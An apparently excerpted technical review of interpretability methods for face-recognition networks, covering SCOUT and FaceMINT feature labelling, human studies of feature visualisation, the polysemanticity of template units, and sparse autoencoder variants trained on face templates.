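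The ten features with the highest selectivity go on to a second test, which resembles the examiners' inspection. The program collects the 10,000 photographs that excite the feature most and calculates the agreement score, the share of them that CLIP assigns to the concept:

Aₙ(c) = (number of top photographs with a concept score above ½) / (number of top photographs)

The procedure discards features with an agreement below 80 percent. The whole procedure, including later tests in which the program edits templates, takes less than five minutes per concept on one graphics card.

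Todorov and colleagues ran the search for "bald" on four face networks, two convolutional and two transformers, and report these figures for the feature they selected in each:

| Network | Type | Selectivity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, 50 layers | convolutional | 0.719 | 99.9% |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | convolutional | 0.572 | 99.9% |
| AdaFace, ViT | transformer | 0.794 | 100.0% |
| CosFace, Swin | transformer | 0.593 | 92.3% |

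The ArcFace row shows that the two scores measure different things. Nearly all of that feature's top photographs show bald people, so the label fits what excites it most. But its selectivity is 0.572, so it may fail to fire on up to 43 percent of the clearest bald heads in the collection. If the feature is zero for a photograph, the person may still be bald, and the network may have represented the baldness through other features.

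A transformer has the highest scores in the table. This is weak evidence because it covers only one concept, but it suggests that transformer features can have clear meanings even when it is hard to compute images that activate them, as with SwinFace.

The number of photographs per person affects the agreement score. Training makes the templates of one person's photographs similar, so a feature that responds strongly to one picture of a bald actor will probably respond strongly to his others. If the collection holds 300 pictures of him, they could fill the top of the list. CLIP would correctly label all 300 as bald, and the agreement would be close to 100 percent, even if the feature responded to his nose. Todorov and colleagues therefore removed repeated identities from the top 10,000. FaceMINT's protocol rejects a feature only if all its photographs show the same person, and some of its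 lists of 256 contain dozens of pictures of one person.

### How far to trust the two scores

SCOUT can find features for things that standard lists of facial attributes omit. Todorov and colleagues show features for "singing" (89.9 percent agreement), "forehead dot" (82.5 percent) and "long red hair" (84.1 percent). They do not report how many concepts they tried without success, so SCOUT, like FaceMINT, gives no estimate of the share of features that can be named. Because SCOUT starts from words, it also never looks for a feature that responds to something nobody thought to type in. This could be a serious gap for faces, since many of the differences people use to recognise each other have no common name.

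The agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing how common the concept is. If half the people in a collection are smiling, a feature that has nothing to do with smiles will reach about 50 percent. The 83.9 percent that Todorov and colleagues report for a "smiling" feature in the ArcFace network is therefore less impressive than the 99.9 percent for "bald", a much rarer trait. The selectivity of the "smiling" feature is only 0.249. It would have about the same selectivity if it fired on 25 percent of smiling faces and none of the others, or on 95 percent of smiling faces and 70 percent of the others. The first is more likely, because the average feature in these autoencoders fires on only 0.4 percent of photographs. Reporting both rates, and the agreement for randomly chosen photographs, would make the results easier to judge.

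CLIP also selects the photographs that define the concept and later uses the same six phrases to check whether the top photographs show it. If CLIP misclassified very short fair hair as baldness, the error would affect both scores and be undetectable from either. A human examiner would probably notice it. But two examiners can't check 10,000 photographs per feature, and CLIP applies the same standard to all of them.

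Finally, high agreement with one concept doesn't rule out a second. Rot and colleagues labeled one AdaFace feature "bald white men". A search for "bald" could return such a feature with perfect agreement, but the label "bald" would leave out that the people in its photographs are also white and male.

### Do photographs or computed images help people more?

Early work on activation maximisation was partly motivated by the hope that computed images would be more informative than photographs. A photograph that excites a unit for feathers usually shows a whole bird, often against the sky, so a viewer can't tell which part of the image the unit responds to. A computed image should contain only what excites the unit. Between 2020 and 2023, overlapping teams of researchers, mostly in Tübingen, tested this idea on people, using networks that classify everyday objects.

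Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first of these experiments in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. A participant saw nine images that strongly excited a channel of the classifier Inception-V1 and nine that had the opposite effect. The images were either photographs or pictures computed with the method of Olah and colleagues. The participant then had to decide which of two new photographs would excite the channel more, a choice that guessing would get right 50 percent of the time.

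The ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with computed images and 92 percent of the time with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. With photographs, participants were also more confident and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on neural networks did no better than lay people.

Testing with photographs may favor photographs as explanations. Borowski and colleagues consider this fair because the purpose of an explanation is to predict how a network treats natural images. Their reasoning holds for face verification, where every image that matters is a photograph.

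A photograph might still help people recognise similar pictures without teaching them what causes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knew that the unit responded to a dog's eyes rather than the whole dog should do well.

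Computed images gave no clear advantage over photographs, even in the setting that should have suited them best. The 323 people recruited online were right about 67 percent of the time with computed images, and between 66 and 67 percent of the time with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. People who saw no reference images were still right 60 percent of the time. Both kinds of image therefore helped a little, but most of the success above chance came from the test pictures themselves.

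*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the third study, was much larger. It used the first study's task and collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Accuracy with photographs was roughly 80 percent for every network. It was higher than with computed images in every network where the researchers tested both, including one with robust training, although robust training did make the computed images more helpful. The researchers did not test computed images for transformers because they knew of no method they considered sound.

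The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They took the test photographs from the 99th percentile of each unit's responses instead of the extreme ends, so the unit still responded more strongly to them than to 99 percent of photographs. People's accuracy dropped sharply when the explanations were photographs, and almost to chance when they were computed images. It dropped further when the test photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the hard version.

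### What researchers have measured since

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that even the easy results were partly an artefact of the task. They repeated the experiment for two of the nine networks but replaced the photographs that excited each unit most with ones from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 of 50,000. These contain almost no information about the unit, so participants should have been guessing, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for the convolutional ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the transformer ViT-B/32.

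Colin and colleagues attribute this to a process of elimination. Participants can often rule out one of the two test photographs because it resembles the images that excite the unit least. The effect is large enough to reverse the ranking of two networks. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues measured 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32, which made the convolutional network look easier to understand. But the transformer gains more over its own baseline, at more than 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

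The finding casts more doubt on the absolute numbers than on the comparison between photographs and computed images. In one version of their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed participants a single strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting ones, which gave them much less opportunity to answer by elimination. Participants still scored higher with photographs (73 percent) than with computed images (64 percent).

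Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two pictures with two new tasks. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. For each feature, they showed participants an image computed with MACO, nine top-activating photographs, and heat maps of where the feature responded in those photographs. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. Others described the feature in their own words. After quality checks, the analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

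On the clicking task, a score of 50 is chance and 100 matches the strongest response in the picture. Median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a general-purpose network, to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs. People can therefore learn something about features from such material, even when they can't answer by elimination.

People are less good at knowing when they have described a feature correctly. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed less for DINOv2 than for any other network. FaceMINT's requirement that two examiners agree independently is a sensible precaution against such false confidence.

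People best understood the features of networks that responded to small, well-defined regions. This is a loose guide, since it comes from only six networks, but it suggests that a face-recognition feature for caps or forehead marks should be easier to name correctly than one for something spread over the whole face, such as its width.

Participants in the new tasks saw photographs and computed images together, so the results do not show which helped more. The evidence that photographs help more therefore comes from the studies up to 2023, which used an older method of computing images. None of these prediction experiments used a face network. FaceMINT's survey covered face features, but participants had to name what the photographs shared, not predict a feature's response to a new one.

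### What the top of the list hides

The drop at the 99th percentile is a reason for caution when labelling face features from their top photographs. At the upper end of FaceMINT's range, a feature fires on about 17,000 photographs, and the examiners look at 256 of them, or 1.5 percent. If those 256 all show old men with beards, the feature might respond only to old men with beards, or it might also respond moderately to old men in general or to any beard. The top 256 could be the same in each case, and a traveller's photograph is far more likely to fall among the moderate responses than among the strongest. SCOUT's list of 10,000 reaches further down the ranking but still starts from the top. A simple remedy is to check a few photographs from each level of the ranking to see where the label stops fitting. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the weaker responses might belong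 to a separate group with a different cause. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no gap to mark where an examiner should stop.

A template unit can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and both count equally toward the match score. Two templates with −0.6 in the same position add 0.36 to the sum behind the score, just as two templates with 0.6 do. A list of the highest values therefore covers only half of what the unit contributes to matches, and inspecting the bottom of the ranking covers the rest. Borowski and colleagues found that participants tended to do better when they saw both ends.

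For a sparse feature, the bottom of the ranking is much less useful, because the value is zero for nearly all photographs. Rot and colleagues found that the lowest-ranked photographs resembled a random sample of the collection. The opposite concept, if the network represents it at all, may have its own feature. SCOUT would give a feature for thick hair a negative selectivity for "bald" and skip it, because it keeps only the highest scores. Finding that feature would require a separate search for "thick hair".

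A ranking can only include images that are in the collection. If Glint360K contained no one with a bindi, the feature that Rot and colleagues labelled "bindi" would still have 256 top-ranked images. These might show moles, or reflections on foreheads, and the examiners would name the feature after those or fail to name it. Computed images have an advantage in principle, because the search for them is not limited to existing photographs.

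Most of the people in Glint360K are white, according to Rot and colleagues, so fewer photographs can reveal the features that distinguish faces within other groups, and those features may fall below the firing range. The four networks in SCOUT also learned from other collections and may have features for things that are rare in Glint360K. To find out what a feature responds to at an airport gate, a researcher would have to rank photographs taken at the gate.

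## Why a single template unit resists a label

Measurements on a trained face network found several kinds of information in every template unit, which makes a single unit hard to label. The match score does not reward a network for keeping one meaning in one unit. FaceMINT and SCOUT instead label directions from sparse autoencoders, although labelling the template's 512 units would be simpler, since it would take 512 ranked lists rather than half a million and no extra network.

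### Rotating every template changes no decision

Rotating the two short templates earlier changed their numbers but not their score. For full templates, a rotation is a 512-by-512 table of weights Q that replaces each template p with Qp. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, which in matrix notation means that QᵀQ is the identity matrix, the table that leaves every template as it is. Therefore

(Qp) · (Qq) = pᵀQᵀQq = p · q

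and the cosine similarity of every pair stays the same.

Suppose unit 1 of a network measured only beards and unit 2 only glasses. An engineer then adds a layer that rotates these two coordinates by 45 degrees. Unit 1 now holds 0.71 times the beard value minus 0.71 times the glasses value, and unit 2 holds 0.71 times their sum. Both units have become polysemantic, although the new network accepts and rejects the same pairs as the old one at every threshold. A random rotation of all 512 units would make each new unit a mix of all the old ones, with typical weights of about 0.04.

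The beard information survives the rotation along a direction that combines two units, since 0.71 times unit 1 plus 0.71 times unit 2 gives the old beard value back. A template may or may not contain features that people can name, but the score gives no reason to expect them on the 512 existing axes rather than on any of the infinitely many other sets of axes.

### What could still favour the existing axes

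*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) lists activation functions, normalisation, the optimiser and the initial weights among the other parts of a network that may make some directions special. The best evidence concerns activation functions, the non-linear functions that a layer applies to each unit separately.

Bird trained small networks to compress and reconstruct pictures, including handwritten digits, and applied the activation function along a chosen set of slanted directions instead of the usual axes. Bird then swept a cone through the space of compressed pictures and counted how many fell inside it at each angle. After training, the compressed pictures were concentrated around the slanted directions and not around the usual axes. Bird had chosen an optimiser and initial weights that treat all directions alike and had left out normalisation, so the activation function was the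 only remaining cause.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), researchers counted how many units in a layer of an object classifier matched a single concept from a fixed list, then rotated the layer and counted again. Rotation lowered the count in a standard classifier, where the layer ends in a function that replaces negative values with zero. The count stayed the same in a version without that function and rose in a third network, which also lacked it. Both networks without the function had far fewer matching units than the standard classifier before rotation.

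A face template is probably more like a layer without an activation function, because the last step in ArcFace only rescales each unit. The template therefore lacks the best-documented reason for meanings to correspond to individual units, although that reason may still apply in earlier layers.

The rescaling step depends on the axes, but it may make individual units harder to interpret. If it gives all 512 units the same spread, a unit that tracked only lighting would contribute as much to the score as any other. The loss penalises differences between photographs of the same person, so distributing the lighting information thinly over many units would give a lower loss than concentrating it in one. Nobody seems to have tested this in a face network.

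The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also depend on the axes. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studies models in which the loss depends on two sets of weights only through their product. A face network in training is similar, because its loss depends on the products of templates and stored centres. Singh proves that plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, does not depend on the choice of axes in such models. If two runs start from weights that differ only by a rotation, their final weights also differ only by a rotation.

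Adam, an optimiser, scales the step for each weight by the size of that weight's recent gradients. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1), gradient descent moves the weights along (3, 1), but Adam's first step is along (1, 1). After a 45-degree rotation, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's first step is again along (1, 1). In the old coordinates that direction is (1, 0), so changing the axes has changed the direction in which the weights move. Singh trained two copies of a transformer that started out computing the same function but had rotated weights in their attention layers. With Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the relevant weight products differed by 56 percent.

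Dependence on the axes doesn't make the units readable, and it may be weak in face-recognition networks. According to *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotating the weights made Adam train worse in every setting tested, but the effect was smaller in ResNets, which are convolutional networks common in face recognition.

### One label for two causes

When a unit does mix two things, its top-activating photographs can hide one of them completely. Let a unit's value be

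u = 1.0 × A + 0.8 × B

where A is the strength of a beard and B the strength of heavy eye make-up. Each strength runs from 0 to 3, and no photograph in the collection shows both. The highest value that make-up can produce is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so every photograph above 2.4 shows a beard. An examiner who looks only at the top of the ranking will label the unit "beard".

Suppose the collection holds a million photographs, including 10,000 with a beard and 10,000 with make-up, with the strengths of both spread evenly between 0 and 3. The unit is zero for all the others. The top 256 photographs all have values above 2.9 and show beards, as do the next 1,700 or so. But among photographs with values between 1.2 and 2.4, about 4,000 show beards and 5,000 show make-up, so the label is wrong for most of them. If the system compares two photographs with the strongest make-up, the unit adds 2.4 × 2.4 =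 5.76 to the sum behind the score, and an explanation based on the label would attribute this to beards, although neither person has one.

Activation maximisation has a different problem with this unit, because it can compute an image that shows both causes even though no photograph does. A bearded face with full eye make-up would reach 3 + 2.4 = 5.4, far above the photographs' maximum of 3, so the program may well return a blend that looks like nobody in the collection.

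Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a unit in a 50-layer object classifier that responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dog-like animals. To measure how much a unit's top-ranked images matter to the classifier, they set each unit to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the accuracy and the loss changed on each of 50,000 test images. On average, the 15 images that most activated a unit accounted for 0.26 percent of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5 percent, and the top tenth for 31 percent. A template unit has a value for every photograph, so 256 photographs from Glint360K would be a much smaller sample, about 0.0015 percent of the collection.

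Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. A vision-language model estimates how likely each concept on a list is to be present in each image, and a program searches for the set of at most ten concepts whose weighted sum best predicts the unit's value over its whole range. For the unit in the example, the result should be close to "1.0 × beard + 0.8 × make-up". As with SCOUT, the method can only find concepts that are on the list.

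### What the units of one face network track

The most detailed measurements of single template units come from psychologists at the University of Texas at Dallas and engineers at the University of Maryland. The measurements appeared first in a preprint by Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, and then in a *Journal of Vision* article by Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021), *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes*. The researchers mainly wanted to know what a scientist could learn about face recognition in the brain by recording one nerve cell at a time, so they used a network in which they could record every unit at once.

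The network was a 101-layer ResNet with a template of 512 units, trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. The test used 22,248 photographs of 3,531 people. It measured how much of the variance, or spread, in each unit's values came from differences between people, between men and women, and between five ranges of viewpoint, from frontal to profile.

| Attribute | Average share of a unit's variance | Highest share in any unit | Units with a statistically reliable difference |
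|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | 76.1% | 100% |
| Gender | 0.45% | 4.1% | 71.5% |
| Viewpoint | 0.20% | 1.8% | 54.7% |

The average identity share of 69 percent is somewhat inflated. With 3,531 people and only about six photographs of each, identity would appear to explain about 16 percent of the variance even in random numbers. Correcting for this lowers the average to about 63 percent, which is still most of the variance. Gender is constant across nearly all photographs of a person, so its 0.45 percent is part of the 69 percent, as is the effect of anything else that stays the same from picture to picture, such as face shape. The identity share shows that the unit's value differs reliably between people, but not which visible trait makes the difference.

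Parde and colleagues then asked how many units the network needs. They compared photographs using only a random subset of units, with 50 random draws for each subset size. They measured accuracy as the probability that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was almost 1.0 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with 4, and 0.72 with 2. The result for 16 units is remarkable for 3 percent of a template, though an airport gate could not run on so few, since it has to keep false matches down to something like one in a million.

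The units measure largely different things, since the absolute correlation was below 0.17 for 95 percent of pairs. Each unit therefore separates people in its own way, and a few units together narrow down who someone is.

Predicting the other attributes takes many more units. With the whole template, a simple classifier got gender right for 91.1 percent of photographs, and a linear formula predicted the angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees on average. Gender accuracy fell steadily as the researchers removed units, and with 32 units the predictions of head angle were no better than chance. Each unit contains so little information about gender or head angle that a program has to combine many units to predict either.

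### Directions that separate what units mix

Two units that mix the same two causes in different proportions can be enough to separate them. Add a second unit to the example of the beard and the make-up, with the value v = 0.8 × A − 1.0 × B. Then

u + 0.8v = 1.64 × A  and  0.8u − v = 1.64 × B

so one direction responds only to beards and another only to make-up, although neither unit does.

Parde and colleagues looked for such directions with principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the templates vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on until there are 512 directions. Information about identity lay mainly in roughly the first 150, gender mainly between 150 and 200, and viewpoint beyond 200. A smaller part of the gender information lay around directions 2 to 10.

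The researchers then measured the angle between each original unit and each new direction. A unit tuned to viewpoint, for example, should lie close to the directions that carry viewpoint, but none of the 512 units favored one attribute in this way. Each was about equally similar to the directions for identity, gender and viewpoint, as a randomly chosen axis would be. All these results also held in a second face network with a different architecture. This agrees with the rotation argument that the information is arranged in an orderly way in the space, but the units are not aligned with that arrangement.

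The new directions separate broad kinds of information, but they aren't a list of labels. Nobody has shown that direction 40, for example, stands for one visible trait. The researchers also needed photographs with known gender and viewpoint to find out which directions carried that information.

### The case against visualising template units

Parde and colleagues conclude that computing images for the top layer of a face network offers "limited, and possibly misleading, insight". Their first reason is that an image of what activates a unit is easy to interpret in early layers, where each unit responds to a particular place in the picture, but a template unit has no such place. Their second is the rotation argument, that any set of perpendicular axes would separate people equally well. They judge a unit's importance by how well it separates people over its whole range, which an image that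 produces its highest value can't show.

The point about location is the weaker of the two, because the output units of an object classifier also respond to the whole picture, yet activation maximisation gives recognisable images for many of them. The point about axes is harder to answer, and it fits a later finding by Rot and colleagues that directions from a sparse autoencoder gave more coherent images than single template units did. But it applies only to units and is no objection to computing an image for a well-chosen direction. Parde and colleagues computed no images themselves, so their warning rests on the measurements and on reasoning about them.

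### Units that look tuned to one person

Other researchers have found template units that seem to have a clear meaning. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, examined DeepID2+, one of the most accurate face networks of its time, which also had 512 units in its top layer. For each of several people not in the training data, they looked for the unit that best distinguished that person's photographs from everyone else's. One unit could be active for nearly all pictures of George W. Bush, for example, and another inactive for nearly all of them. For some people, the best unit alone was right about 97 percent of the time, while guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The best unit for some attributes did equally well.

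The same network doesn't fit the idea of a unit reserved for one person. A typical unit was active on 57 percent of the photographs, and a typical photograph activated 57 percent of the units. When Sun and colleagues replaced every value with a 1 if the unit was active and a 0 if it was not, accuracy on a standard set of face pairs fell only from 98.70 to 97.67 percent. Whether a unit is active therefore matters much more in this network than how strongly it is active, but a list of the strongest responses ranks photographs by strength.

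A rough calculation shows how a unit can look tuned to a person when no unit is reserved for anyone. It assumes that each person's average value on each of 512 units is a random draw from a bell curve, and that identity accounts for 69 percent of a unit's variance, as in the network that Parde and colleagues studied. If each unit's values are measured in standard deviations from their mean, a person's highest average across the 512 units will be about 2.5. A cutoff of 1.5 on that unit would accept about 97 percent of the person's photographs and reject about 93 percent of everyone else's, for an average accuracy of 95 percent.

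This is close to the 97 percent that Sun and colleagues report for some people, and they could also choose units that were unusually low for a person, which doubles the number of candidates. The comparison is only approximate because the responses of DeepID2+ do not follow a bell curve, since about half of them are zero or nearly so. Still, high accuracy from the best of 512 units is weak evidence that the unit is about that person. In a collection of 3,531 people, about four others would have an average at least as high on the same unit, and they need not share any visible trait with the first. Their photographs would fill the top of the ranking, and an examiner would find no common pattern in them.

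Parde and colleagues call template units "identity-separator units" rather than units tuned to an identity. A low value on such a unit helps identify a person, just as a high one does, because it rules out everyone whose values are usually high.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, make a stronger claim for selective units. They showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to VGG-16, an older face network. They called a unit identity-selective if its responses differed reliably between celebrities, and said it encoded a person if its response to that person was more than two standard deviations above the average for all 50. Some units encoded one person and others several, and the share that encoded several grew in later layers.

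The researchers also recorded from 667 nerve cells in the amygdala and hippocampus of patients being treated for epilepsy. Of these cells, 76 (11 percent) responded differently to different celebrities. Here too, some cells responded to one person and some to several. Celebrities who produced similar activity across the network's later layers also tended to produce similar activity across the cells.

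The two-standard-deviation rule is easy to satisfy. If a unit's average responses to 50 people followed a bell curve, the unit would have about a 37 percent chance of encoding exactly one of them by this definition, and about a 32 percent chance of encoding two or more. A fully distributed code would therefore also contain many units of both types.

Removing units gives better evidence, because it tests what the network needs. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the units that encoded a single person, recognition suffered about as much as when they switched off a random 10 percent of all units. Switching off those that encoded several people did even less harm. The network could evidently recognise people without either group, as one would expect if the information about each person is spread over many units. However, the units that were not identity-selective could not tell people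 apart on their own, even with a new set of 50 celebrities, whereas every unit could in the network that Parde and colleagues measured. This discrepancy may come from the network, the layers (Wang and colleagues studied all of them) or the number of photographs, since weak differences are harder to detect with 500 than with 22,248.

It may still be possible to label some of the units that encode several people. When the researchers arranged all the faces by similarity, 25 percent of these units in one late layer of VGG-16 and 37 percent in another encoded people who lay close together. Such a unit could respond to something these people have in common.

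Activation functions may explain part of the disagreement between the studies. The late layers of VGG-16 that produced these results replace negative values with zero, and the many zeros in DeepID2+ suggest that it does the same. This step acts on each unit separately, which can favor representing a meaning with a single unit. Templates from ArcFace and similar models lack this step at the end, so the older findings may not apply to them.

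### Computing a separate image for each cause

If a unit responds to several things, a researcher can try to compute one image for each. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) does this by changing the image from which activation maximisation starts. Erhan and colleagues had found that most searches from random noise end at much the same image, so the other things the unit responds to may never appear.

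The program collects the images that activate the unit most. For units inside the network, Nguyen and colleagues used the top 2 percent, or 1,000 images out of 50,000. The program represents each image by the values of a late layer, then reduces those values to two numbers, which place similar images close together on a map. It divides the map into clusters, usually ten. For each cluster, it averages the 15 images nearest the centre and starts activation maximisation from this blurred average.

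For the "grocery store" unit of an object classifier, the results included rows of fruit and vegetables, a cashier's desk and the front of a shop seen from the car park. A single image could only have shown one of these or combined fragments of all of them. In the beard and make-up example, the top 2 percent of a million photographs is 20,000, which includes every bearded and every made-up face, so the map should show both groups, while FaceMINT's 256 photographs would show only beards.

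The method works less well on units inside the network than on output units, whose meaning is known. One such inner unit produced images that seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top photographs also showed whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues could not decide whether it responded to "something underwater" or to several unrelated things that the clustering had failed to separate. For another unit, searches that started from a photocopier and from a truck both ended at a yellow dog. The researchers also must choose the number of clusters by hand, so the number of images doesn't show how many different things activate a unit.

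With faces, a map based on templates would tend to group photographs by person rather than by beards or make-up, unless the researcher kept only one photograph per person, as Todorov and colleagues did. Face crops are also aligned, so the average of 15 of them is already a blurred face. A face-like result that started from this average is therefore less informative than one that started from noise.

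Even a complete set of images for one unit would describe only that unit's axis, and rotating the template space could replace that axis without changing any decision. The alternative is to use a sparse autoencoder to look for better directions first, then compute or collect images for those directions.

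## Splitting a template into sparse features before labelling them

Principal component analysis gives 512 directions to label, which may be too few. A face network that stores features in superposition can use many more, for features as different as eyeglasses and the look of a newborn. A sparse autoencoder provides thousands or tens of thousands of directions, and each template uses only a small share of them.

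Researchers developed the method mainly on language models. Rot and Grm (2024) applied it to face templates in *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They looked for the images that most activate each feature and concluded that the technique carries over well to face networks. They also found computed images useful as a further check on what a feature means. Their larger FaceMINT study, written with four colleagues, reports the numbers needed to judge how well the technique carries over.

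### From template to sparse code and back

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a template into a long list of mostly zero values called the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the template from the code. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, write the standard version in three steps:

h = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc

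f = ReLU(h)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In FaceMINT, x is a template of 512 numbers. The encoder subtracts an offset, b_dec, from x and computes 65,536 weighted sums of the result, one for each feature. It adds a bias to each sum, and the ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The resulting values form the code f, and features with non-zero values are active. Each feature has a dictionary vector, a column of 512 numbers in the table W_dec. The decoder multiplies each active feature's dictionary vector by the feature's value, adds up the results and adds b_dec back to get the reconstruction, x̂.

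Training needs only stored templates. The face network stays fixed, and nobody tells the autoencoder what the photographs show. The training program adjusts the two tables of weights, about 34 million numbers each, to lower the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of all feature values is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty matters a great deal. When Rot and colleagues reduced λ almost to zero, the average AdaFace template had 25,280 active features. At the setting they chose, it had 445.

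A template of two numbers shows how the penalty works. Suppose the dictionary holds the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the template is (0.6, 0.8). Two codes reconstruct it perfectly. One uses 0.6 of the first vector and 0.8 of the second, so its values add up to 1.4. The other uses only the third vector, with a value of 1. Training favours the second code because its penalty is smaller.

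### How the variants keep most of the code at zero

The standard penalty grows with the size of each value, so it lowers the values of features that should be active as well as removing the others. This side effect is called shrinkage. Suppose a template is exactly one dictionary vector of length 1, so the correct value for that feature is 1. If the autoencoder assigns it the value z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, z is 0.9, and the reconstruction is 10 percent too short.

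Gated autoencoders calculate separately whether each feature should be active and how large its value should be. The penalty applies only to the on-or-off part, so it no longer shrinks the values. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this eliminated shrinkage in language models and halved the number of active features needed for a comparable reconstruction.

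TopK autoencoders drop the penalty. They keep the k largest values in each code and set the rest to zero, so a researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Features that never enter the top k receive no gradient and can stay unused permanently. The usual remedy is an extra loss term that trains these dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

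TopK gives every template the same number of active features, whether the photograph shows a plain frontal face or a man with a cap, sunglasses and a microphone. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of templates, so with an average of 32, one template might have 20 active features and another 44. SCOUT trains with BatchTopK, then replaces the batch-wide limit with a fixed cutoff so that the code for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

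JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. Suppose a feature responds with 1.0 to baseball caps and with 0.3 to dark hair. A standard autoencoder can remove the response to dark hair with a bias of −0.3, but this also lowers the response to caps to 0.7. A JumpReLU threshold just above 0.3 removes the response to dark hair and leaves the response to caps at 1.0.

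### Aiming activation maximisation at a sparse feature

To compute an image for a sparse feature, a program attaches the encoder to the end of the face network. It then follows the gradient of the feature's value back through the encoder, the template and the face network to the image. The remaining steps are the same as for a template unit.

The zeros in the code can prevent a gradient search from starting, a problem that template units don't have. If the chosen feature is inactive, a small change to the image leaves its value at zero, so the gradient is zero for every pixel. A search that begins with noise will usually start with the feature inactive, because the features that FaceMINT's examiners label fire on at most 1 photograph in 1,000. One solution is to maximise the encoder's weighted sum before the cutoff, which changes smoothly even when the feature is off. Rot and colleagues describe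 their objective only as the activation of the chosen component. If they used the value after the cutoff, zero gradients may be why some of their searches failed.

The computed image also depends on the feature's encoder weights, which can differ from its dictionary vector. Suppose two features have the overlapping dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To measure the first without also picking up the second, the encoder needs the weights (1, −0.75), because these give 1 for (1, 0) and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for (0.6, 0.8). An image that maximises this weighted sum will have a low second coordinate as well as a high first one. If the features were "beard" and "old", the image for "beard" might look unusually young.

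### What FaceMINT's autoencoders learned

Rot and colleagues trained each autoencoder for ten passes through the templates of Glint360K, which took about two hours on one graphics card. They tried a range of settings for each type and kept those that reconstructed the templates almost perfectly:

| Network | Autoencoder | Active features per template | Live features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
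| AdaFace | standard | 445 | 94.9% | 0.0000 |
| AdaFace | gated | 342 | 96.3% | 0.0026 |
| AdaFace | TopK | 400 | 99.0% | 0.0003 |
| AdaFace | JumpReLU | 941 | 66.5% | 0.0001 |
| SwinFace | standard | 206 | 64.3% | 0.0000 |
| SwinFace | gated | 301 | 78.1% | 0.0000 |
| SwinFace | TopK | 200 | 94.2% | 0.0000 |
| SwinFace | JumpReLU | 245 | 14.6% | 0.0000 |

A feature counts as live if it fired at least once during training. The errors are tiny compared with the 0.91 to 0.95 measured when the penalty was so strong that no features fired. Even the gated autoencoder for AdaFace loses less than a third of 1 percent of what there is to reconstruct.

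These codes use a small fraction of the dictionary's 65,536 features, but that is still a lot of features. The JumpReLU code for AdaFace has 941 non-zero values, almost twice the number of values in the template. An accurate reconstruction from so many features is weak evidence that the features mean anything. By Carathéodory's theorem, positive amounts of at most 512 dictionary vectors can reproduce any template exactly, even if the vectors are random, as long as the dictionary's vectors point in all directions.

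SwinFace needs about half as many active features as AdaFace, which Rot and colleagues take as a sign that the two networks encode faces differently. A simpler possible explanation is that SwinFace templates vary in only about 200 independent directions, so 200 dictionary vectors are enough to represent any of them. A principal component analysis of the templates would test this.

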